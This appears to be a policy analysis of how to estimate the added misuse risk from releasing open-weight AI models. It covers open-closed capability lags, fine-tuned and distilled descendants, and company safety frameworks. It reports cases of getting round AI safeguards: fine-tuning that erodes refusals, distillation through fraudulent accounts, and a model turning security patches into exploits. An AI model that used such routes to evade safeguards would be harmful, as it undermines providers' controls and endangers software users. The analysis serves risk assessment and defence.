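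Criminal investigations could provide more direct evidence. A seized computer shows which models its owner had downloaded and which accounts they used, and investigators could record this in a standard way. There would be few cases, they would come late, and they would overrepresent careless attackers. For attackers who are ordinary users, surveys of how people of similar age and education use AI would give a rough upper limit on the share who rely only on search, since attackers are probably at least as interested in useful tools as other people. Surveys would provide almost no evidence about state attackers.

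Until better evidence exists, an assessor should publish the average margin, the margin for each group, and the range of averages that plausible weights produce. If nothing is known about the weights, the average in the example could be from 3 to 9 points, as long as every attacker belongs to one of the three groups. A developer who would withhold M at 3 points, or release it at 9, does not need to know the weights. If the decision would change somewhere in between, the developer most needs to find out how many attackers still work without AI.

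## Counting a release as earlier availability

Every margin so far, including the weighted average, describes the day of release. Stronger open models keep appearing, so a margin measured in June may be gone by October. Many supporters of open weights therefore argue that a release only brings forward a capability that another open model would soon have supplied. On this view,

added harm = extra harm per month × months until an equivalent open model appears

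In the invented example, M raises the success rate from 10% to 13% for people who have search and existing open models. If these people make 50 attempts a month, 5 succeed without M and 6.5 succeed with it, so M adds 1.5 successes a month. M adds 6 successes in total if an equivalent model comes out after four months, and 10.5 if one comes out after seven. If no equivalent comes out, M adds 18 in a year.

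After the equivalent appears, people still complete 6.5 attempts a month. The formula excludes these attempts because people would by then have had the capability without M. It covers only one release, not the total across a series.

The formula also assumes that M doesn't change how often people try, which may be wrong if M is cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on the same hacking tasks, at the developers' advertised prices. If M's low price led people to make 60 attempts a month instead of 50, they would complete 7.8, and M would add 2.8 a month instead of 1.5.

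### Two different lags

Most published estimates measure the release lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The formula instead needs the time between one open-weight release and the next one that is at least as capable.

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo shows how much a release's lag behind closed models can differ from how much earlier it makes a capability openly available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, 175 days after a closed model reached the same score. Putting 175 days into the formula gives 8.6 extra completed attempts. But Moonshot had already published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Ergo, on 4 November. Judged by this index, Ergo made no capability available earlier, so the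 number of months in the formula should be zero. Ergo could still add something for people who find it easier to run, or on tasks the index doesn't cover.

The open-to-open interval can be roughly estimated from the dated scores that the research organisation Epoch AI publishes for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Later open-weight model with a higher score | Release | Days between |
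|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 13 |

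The average is 65 days, which would mean about 3 extra completed attempts in the example. If anything, the true intervals are shorter, because a model can be equivalent without scoring higher. Kimi K2 Thinking came within 0.2 points of Qwen3 in early November 2025, almost four weeks before DeepSeek-V3.2. The uncertainty range around each of these scores is roughly 10 points wide.

A general index can't show that two models are equally useful for an attack, however. It also matters who develops the next model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3, two months later. That interval doesn't show how much earlier the release of GLM-5.2 made such capabilities available, because Z.ai made both models and could have withheld both.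 The assessor needs to know how long another developer would have taken to release a comparable model.

### "Someone else will release it"

On release day, the number of months by which a release brings availability forward is a forecast, and simple extrapolation can get it badly wrong. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to one Artificial Analysis index in June and projected that open models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. He didn't trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put the leading open model 93 days behind.

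Forecasts of the next open release depend on a few companies that can change their plans. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also reported that American companies were making it harder to train on their models' outputs, and that Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. The Japanese site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* summarised an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark.

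RedMonk also noted that almost all of the largest and most capable open-weight models come from China, as do all the models in the table above. Chinese export restrictions, which Beijing was reportedly considering in July, could stop all four Chinese companies at once, even though having four seems to protect against any one of them dropping out.

An assessor should therefore give some weight to the possibility that no equivalent appears. Suppose there is an 80% chance of an equivalent after four months and a 20% chance of none within a year. The expected harm over that year is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 18 = 8.4 completed attempts, 40% more than the 6 in the most likely case.

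Releasing M can also make the next model arrive sooner. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training. Because GLM-5.2's weights were public, another company with enough skill and computing power could have trained GLM-5.2 further. Techniques spread as well. In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that closed developers often adopt techniques from open models, and that advances in closed systems often inform open research.

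This makes the formula misleading in hindsight. If an equivalent appears four months after M but would have taken six months without M, the added harm seems to be 6 completed attempts when it is actually 9. Nobody can observe that six-month interval, so an assessor who relies on past intervals between releases will tend to underestimate the harm.

The monthly margin can also change, because M's weights stay available while other people improve the tools and training methods they use with it. If M's margin grew from 3 points to 5 after two months, M would add 8 completed attempts over four months instead of 6.

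If another open model would soon have served attackers, it would also have served researchers and businesses, so a developer who counts only four months of harm should count only four months of benefits. Some developers argue that their release is harmless because a substitute is coming and valuable because nothing else offers the same capability. Both claims can be true only if the substitute would match the released model for attackers but not for legitimate users, and a developer who believes that should explain why.

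### How far open models trail closed ones

The closed-to-open lag is still useful as a measure of the time defenders have to prepare.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about three months on average since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it recalculated the models' scores many times from randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient because a model that is probably weaker can pass it. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

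Epoch AI gave two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, perhaps because their developers focus more on improving public scores. Developers of closed models also don't always release their most capable ones.

Raschka's method gives shorter lags partly because he measures on the day an open model's weights come out, when the gap is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither its score nor the closed model it matched had changed. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the long waits between open releases. The average is more informative for defenders, but a developer who wants to show that open models have nearly caught up would prefer the release-day figure.

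AISI measured the lag only on cyber tasks. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested them on simulated corporate networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

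AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter. It treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. Neither open model had to match the large jumps in cyber capability that closed models made in April 2026, and AISI did not predict how long open models would take to match them.

The best estimate since then comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch, 16 October 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap widened between July and October. Z.ai's own figures suggest no lag on one benchmark, CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws. According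 to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers choose which benchmarks to publicise, so an assessor should give more weight to Epoch's index than to a single favourable score.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how useful the trailing model is. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a three-month lag matters more once the trailing model is good enough to be useful, and this is probably true for attackers too.

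### What defenders do with the time

The policy researcher Helen Toner has called defenders' preparation time an "adaptation buffer". Anthropic tried to use this buffer in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that similarly capable models had reached malicious users. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's ranking supports their view that GLM-5.3 is strong at hacking.

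Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders who spend the whole lag finding flaws and leave the updates until the end may therefore get much less protection than one would expect from the number of flaws they find.

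The benefit of a delay also depends on what attackers do in the meantime. The formula assumes that they go ahead with their existing tools. Over four months they would then succeed in 20 of 200 attempts without M and 26 with it, so withholding M prevents 6 successful attempts. Suppose instead that they all wait four months for the equivalent model. They then succeed in 26 attempts whether or not the developer withholds M, so the delay only postpones the harm. When attackers wait, a delay reduces harm only if defenders use the time. For example, if defenders cut the success rate with such a model from 13% to 11% in those months, the attackers succeed in 22 attempts, and the delay prevents 4.

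The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments are unlikely to use the lead time to prepare. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, but says the public resists preparing for a threat and then demands action after it causes harm. It cites the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in, and predicts that governments will restrict open weights only after a serious incident. This may be right about legislation, but Anthropic did not have to wait for a new law to work with defenders. Hospitals and small companies are a harder case because they have fewer people to install fixes.

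An open-weight developer can also give defenders a head start by staging its own release. Axios reported that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. A developer gives up little by staging a release compared with withholding the model, but staging helps only the defenders chosen as partners.

Defenders also use open-weight models themselves. Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 when closed models' guardrails got in the way of its July investigation, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The companies that signed the July letter defending open weights argued more broadly that defenders need models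 as capable as the ones attackers use, CBS News reported.

The formula can include this benefit. If M adds 1.5 completed attempts a month but helps defenders stop 1 a month that they would otherwise have missed, the net harm is 0.5 completed attempts a month, or 2 over four months. As with attackers, the assessor has to compare M with what defenders already have. Hugging Face already had GLM-5.2, so a later model of similar strength would have added little to its investigation. If closed providers let vetted defenders past their guardrails, an open release would add even less.

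## Counting fine-tuned, merged and distilled descendants

The calculations so far treat M as a single file that never changes. In practice, people start making new models from a popular release almost immediately, and an attacker can use any of them. They make these derivatives, or descendants, in four main ways:

- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, often to make it better at one subject.
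- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, with no further training.
- Compression stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. The usual method is quantisation, which costs the model some skill but lets people with cheaper computers run it.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the teacher can be a closed model.

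A safety assessment covers only the file tested. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, a model that passes can have descendants that would have failed, and nobody has to test them before people use them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers state this limit in their documentation, and that anyone who distils, merges or realigns a model evaluate it again. Such a notice would clarify what the original tests covered, but it would not give a hobbyist the money or a reason to run new ones.

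### How many descendants there are

The best counts come from Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among the 1.86 million models on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. The other 128 descended from those 18.

Alibaba's Qwen family has the most descendants, but sources give different totals. Hugging Face (2026) published two figures in March. In August, TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared a newer Hugging Face figure with Alibaba's much higher one, which Fortune (2026) had also reported.

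| Qwen derivatives | Date | Who counted, and what |
|---|---|---|
| More than 113,000 | March 2026 | Hugging Face, models in the Qwen family |
| More than 200,000 | March 2026 | Hugging Face, all models tagged with Qwen |
| 151,448 | August 2026 | Hugging Face, derivatives on its own site |
| More than 300,000 | August 2026 | Alibaba, its whole "ecosystem" |

Alibaba also runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, which may explain part of the gap. According to Constellation Research, the August report counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. It put Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, far too many for anyone to test individually.

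These totals miss private copies and can miss models whose uploaders don't name the parent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone, which can sometimes identify the unnamed parents. The totals also include many files that hardly anyone uses, since about half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads and shows that in 2025 they became more concentrated in five families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google's models and DeepSeek.

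The ranking is more useful to an assessor than the totals. A new Qwen model will probably have many more descendants than an equally capable model from an unknown company, so its release-day score is likely to be a poorer guide to what attackers end up with.

### Safety after fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. In *SafeGene* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models from five families for four tasks. The average success rate of attacks meant to draw out harmful behaviour rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. The researchers' repair method lowered the rate to 28.44% with almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks, so a careful fine-tuner can avoid the damage.

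Other studies found less consistent effects. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several fine-tuning methods that need less computing power and found no overall trend in safety. One method made models less safe in all 11 categories tested, while two others improved safety in six categories each. Google's Gemma got worse in all 11 categories, and Meta's Llama was the most robust. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covered 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that safety scores changed with the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as the order of the training examples. Two developers who fine-tune the same model in the same way may therefore get different safety scores.

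Merging can also weaken or restore a model's safety. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), simple merges failed in a few important ways on harmful and dual-use requests, and sometimes refused harmless ones, such as basic medical questions. But *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes merges that restored safety lost in fine-tuning.

Most of these results measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests rather than its capabilities. An attacker who would choose an unrestricted copy anyway gains little when a customer-service model starts refusing slightly less often. Weaker refusals matter more for people who use a descendant without modifying it. To judge marginal risk, an assessor also needs to know whether descendants are more capable than the original or easier to run, and safety scores provide little evidence of either.

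### What belongs to a release

A release can't be responsible for everything that anyone builds from it. A reasonable rule is to count the descendants that would not exist, or would be weaker, without it. If D is a descendant, the release's contribution through D is

s(with D) − s(with the best tools attackers would have had if the release had never happened)

where s is the success rate. Recall that M raises the success rate from 10% to 13% for people with search and existing open models.

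Suppose a team fine-tunes M for the simulated task, and people using the fine-tuned model succeed 20% of the time. With an older open model given the same training, they would have succeeded 15% of the time. If the team would have fine-tuned the older model had M not been released, M's release accounts for 5 percentage points of the success rate. If the older model would have worked just as well after training, M's release accounts for none of it, even though the fine-tuned model is a descendant of M.

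However, the team might not have worked on the older model. Perhaps it took up the project only because M was famous and easy to run. In that case, people would have stayed at 10%, and M's release accounts for the full 10 points. A developer who says that an older model would have served equally well should show this by training that model in the same way, and should explain why somebody would have done that work.

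Suppose someone merges M with N, an existing open model, and people using the merged model succeed 18% of the time. Without M, the best merge available would have given them an 11% success rate, so M's release accounts for 7 points. Without N, they would still have had M, at 13%, so N's release accounts for 5 points. These amounts overlap, so adding them would double-count some of the risk. Dividing the risk between M and N is a separate problem.

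*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging a model with its own base version creates no new risk, because the base model is already public. In tests on one Gemma and one Qwen model, scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed at any mixture (Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%), though scores for avoiding toxic text fell. This is a good argument about the merge, but it doesn't cover the release of the base model, which makes the merge possible, or merges of two models with different strengths.

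A student trained on M's outputs is easy to overlook. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, which works for tracing files but leaves out distillation. Under the rule above, the student counts if it would have been weaker with a different teacher. Suppose the student runs on a laptop and gives people a 12% success rate, while a student of the best older teacher would have given them 9%. Attackers who can run M gain nothing from the student, since M already gives them 13%. Attackers who have only a laptop can't run M, but its release still raises their success rate by 3 percentage points through the student.

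### One skilled team, many users

Tse and colleagues warn that the interaction between their four tiers of attacker matters more than any one tier. Once a professional team publishes a modified model, ordinary users can download and run it without repeating the work.

Suppose there are 100 attackers, and only one can build a specialist version of M. The specialist version adds 8 percentage points to a user's success rate, and the original adds 3. If the skilled attacker keeps the new version private, the average gain is (8 + 99 × 3) ÷ 100, or about 3.1 points. If the attacker publishes it and 33 others switch to it, the average rises to (34 × 8 + 66 × 3) ÷ 100 = 4.7 points. An assessor who assumed that attackers use only the versions they can build themselves would get 3.1 points.

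The clearest real case of harm from modified open-weight models is in image generation, where, according to Casper and colleagues, they have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

People routinely share modified copies of open models. Hugging Face found that the share of downloads going to models from independent developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, as individuals and small groups compressed, adapted and redistributed other people's models. Nearly all of this is legitimate, but an attacker who lacks the skill to modify a model can download a modified one through the same channels. An assessor should therefore take the version a skilled team could make and test it with the people who could download it.

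### Distillation from closed models

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but training on a competitor's outputs without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What it was after |
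|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from account data such as IP addresses, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check this, and the post includes no response from the accused companies. Fortune (2026) touched on where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's test is whether the teacher model's owner has agreed. An article in Just Security treated the accusations as established and noted that OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees got round its access restrictions to collect outputs. OpenAI's account gives Anthropic's some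 support, but both companies compete with DeepSeek.

Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models improved. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement in its post. It also uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

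Distillation can raise the baseline by moving a capability from a monitored service into a file anyone can download. In the invented example, a safeguarded closed model raises the success rate of people with search and existing open models from 10% to 12%. Suppose another company trains an open model on the closed model's answers, and people using this student model succeed 15% of the time. A later open release that takes them to 16% would appear to add 1 point, although it would have added 6 points to the open baseline before the student came out. The closed model's safeguards limited its direct contribution to 2 points, but distillation still raised the open baseline by 5 points.

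The student's release adds risk even if the model only copies what a closed model could already do, because most attackers could not use the closed model freely. The release accounts for the 3 points between 12% and 15%, or more for attackers who avoid monitored services.

Distillation can also follow closed releases quickly. Anthropic says that when it launched a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An assessor can treat a major closed release as a warning that the open baseline may rise, but should not count the capability as freely available until an open model has it. Open developers also make advances of their own, so stopping unauthorised distillation would probably slow the rise without ending it.

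### Testing plausible descendants

Nobody can test every descendant, but a developer can build a few likely ones before release. A reasonable set would be a specialist fine-tune, a merge with the strongest compatible open model, a compressed version for home computers, and a small model distilled from the new one. Each needs a counterpart made in the same way from the best older open model, because the difference between the two is what the release adds. That makes eight models, so a developer with little money should start with the fine-tune and its counterpart.

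Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was, as far as they knew, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also noted that researchers studying tamper resistance have concentrated on fine-tuning and have not tested safeguards as aggressively against merging, compression and distillation.

### An allowance for later improvement

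Tests before release use the methods available at the time, but the weights will still be available when better methods appear. There is little evidence on how much to allow for later improvements. Casper and colleagues call a model's hidden abilities "capability overhangs" and say they are not well understood for open-weight models. They cite research from 2025 in which training on a small number of examples, combined with longer reasoning, raised a model's performance well above the advertised level.

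In the gpt-oss assessment from August 2025, extra effort beyond fine-tuning added at most four points on hacking challenges. But that shows what OpenAI could achieve before release, not what others could do a year later. The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai attributes to further training alone, is a reason not to assume that the gains will be small.

An assessor can estimate how much to allow for later improvements by taking an open model tested a year ago and retesting it, along with its best descendants, using current tools. The gain over the original result estimates how much other people's work added in that year. It is only a rough guide to the next year, so the assessor should repeat the measurement on several models if possible.

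The allowance has to apply to the baseline as well. Suppose a year of improvements in methods would raise the success rate from 13% to 19% for people with M, and from 10% to 13% for people with only the older open models. M's margin after a year would be 6 percentage points. An assessor who made no allowance would report 3, and one who made it only for M would report 9.

### When to test again

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after a material change in training data, later training methods, architecture, agent abilities or the way a model is released. Those are mostly changes that the developer makes. Once the weights are public, most of the important changes happen elsewhere, and the guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that Help Net Security summarised tells businesses to watch for new variants and new misuse techniques. A developer could commit in advance to testing again when:

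- a descendant beats the original by a stated margin on a test related to misuse;
- a compressed version or a student brings similar ability to much cheaper hardware;
- a new training method or scaffold clearly improves other open models of the same age;
- another developer releases a strong model that people can merge with this one;
- investigators link a descendant to a serious attack.

Retesting on fixed dates would catch changes that nobody reports. Hugging Face says interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a first retest at six weeks would cover much of the early work on it. Later retests, perhaps at six and twelve months, are necessary because better methods developed since then also work on old weights.

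Retests need enough data to separate real changes from noise. Models' answers vary from run to run, and the AI systems that grade them make mistakes, so two runs of an unchanged model can disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the sample-size formula used for uplift trials, an assessor would need about 4,000 answers each from the original and fine-tuned models to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, even with perfect grading. Testing the unchanged model several times first shows how much variation to expect.

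Developers can't recall released weights, but a bad test result can give hosting sites a reason to remove the most dangerous descendants and help defenders know what to prepare for. It also corrects the baseline for the developer's next release, which would otherwise be based on the original model's outdated scores.

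## What company policies and official rules allow

Most large AI developers assess their releases under a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will identify and control catastrophic risks. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had one. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks explicitly or implicitly let the company judge the risk of its own models against that of competitors' models.

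| Company | Version | What the company may compare its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | A developer that passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires of itself |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires of itself |
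| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | How strictly it protects the weights |
| Meta | February 2025 | The world without Meta's model | Whether the model counts as Critical |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model counts as dangerous |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model counts as dangerous |

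Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compare a model with what already exists while deciding whether it is dangerous. If it adds little, it doesn't cross the threshold, and the company has no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses apply to models that have already crossed a threshold. OpenAI promised to announce any change, and Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation, so outsiders would have a better chance of noticing if either company used its clause.

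The result can depend on how vague wording is read. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" might or might not include other AI models. In the invented example, M adds 9 points if the phrase covers only search and 3 points if it also covers existing open models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause. The company could adjust its safeguards only if it:

- rigorously confirms that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards;
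- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The condition on overall risk matters most when the rival model is open-weight. Suppose that M and the closed model in the example both count as High. People with search, existing open models and the safeguarded closed model succeed 12% of the time, and M's release raises that rate to 16%. If the closed provider then drops its safeguards because M has none, the rate rises to 22%. A provider that applies the condition honestly will see that dropping its safeguards adds 6 points, and will keep them. If it misjudges this, M's release leads to a total rise of 10 points, although a test on release day would have measured 4.

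A closed provider's promise to stay more protective than its rival is a weak limit when the rival is an open-weight model like M. Nobody monitors or bans the users of a downloaded model, so the provider could remove most of its safeguards and still have more than M.

### The companies' reasons and the problem of checking a rival

Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic lowering its own would be small. OpenAI said such a rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Google DeepMind argued that some protections have much less value unless the whole field adopts them. None of the three mentioned the time and money that safeguards take. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may not want to be the only one spending them, but that a good safety record can also attract customers and staff.

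The argument is reasonable when an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. It works badly for accidents, because more people receive dangerous health advice if two chatbots give it instead of one. It also fails for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues doubt that any aviation regulator would let a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

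Even for misuse, a company has to establish three things before it can rely on the argument:

1. The rival's model has crossed the threshold. Developers struggle to determine this even for their own models, and a company that overrates a rival gives itself a false reason to relax. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some protections secret for commercial or security reasons. Others, such as measures taken before deployment, may not show in the model's behaviour. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different techniques. Developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's.
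3. Lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Anthropic's policy spoke of a "small" increase and OpenAI's of a "meaningful" one, and neither company gave a number. The answer also depends on whether attackers would know about the rival model, switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

The frameworks did not explain how the companies would do any of this. Mistakes also become more likely as the number of rivals grows, because one rival with apparently weaker safeguards is enough to trigger a clause. If a company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a given rival's safeguards to be weaker, and it checks five rivals independently, it has a 41% chance of making that mistake at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). Williams and colleagues expect bias to make such mistakes more likely too, since companies may overrate their own protections and underrate their rivals'.

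Checking a rival's safeguards is much easier when the rival has published its model's weights, because there is no hidden monitoring or filtering to discover. An open-weight release is therefore the event most likely to meet the first two requirements, and the decision then depends entirely on the estimate of total risk.

A company that uses such a clause may also take on legal risk. If it recognised a danger and then removed its protections, it would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

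### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's original framework made the comparison part of the definition of danger. The test worked like this:

1. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes and wrote threat scenarios, the chains of events that could bring each one about.
2. It identified the capabilities each scenario required and assessed whether the model had them.
3. It asked whether the scenario would still occur without this particular model. If it would not, the model "uniquely enabled" the scenario and counted as Critical, and Meta would stop development.

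Let E(T) be 1 if attackers with the tools T can carry out the scenario, and 0 if they can't. With B as the baseline, M uniquely enables the scenario when

E(B with M) = 1 and E(B) = 0

Suppose either of two models, A and M, is enough for attackers to carry out the scenario. If A is already public, it belongs in B, so E(B) is 1 and M passes as safe on this test. If M came out first, A would pass for the same reason. Once both are public, neither uniquely enables the scenario, although attackers could not carry it out if both disappeared. The test therefore constrains only the first developer to release such a model, and if that developer doesn't follow this rule, no developer has to withhold its model.

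Williams and colleagues could not tell exactly how Meta applied the test. Meta's definition of a frontier model also had a gap. It covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, so a model that equalled its best competitor fell outside the framework.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the old policy on 7 April 2026, mostly closes these gaps. Its main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning be a material factor in the outcome. A and M can both be material factors. The framework also covers any model likely to be as advanced as one that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially without safeguards.

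One part of Meta's Critical threshold still covers a model whose deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario when Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned form of release. Falling outside that description helps a developer less than it used to, because a model that only contributes substantially is still rated High. Meta says it will not deploy a High model until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. For an open-weight release, those safeguards have to be tested against people who can train the model further.

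More models will probably meet the threshold, but Meta relaxed the consequences at the same time. A Critical rating used to mean stopping development and now means developing with safeguards. A High rating used to mean no release and now means release with safeguards.

The new framework still mixes baselines. Its main cybersecurity scenarios ask whether AI makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, which is close to a pre-AI baseline. Its definition of an uplift study uses a current baseline, because the comparison group has existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. In the invented example, switching from the first baseline to the second changes the result from 9 points to 4, and Meta does not put a number on "material". One of the framework's cybersecurity checks instead uses a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on what competitors release.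 If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its cybersecurity risk moderate or lower.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind since the survey

Under the 2023 version of its competitor clause, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The October 2024 version dropped those limits. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels, but the clause allowed it to depart from that promise.

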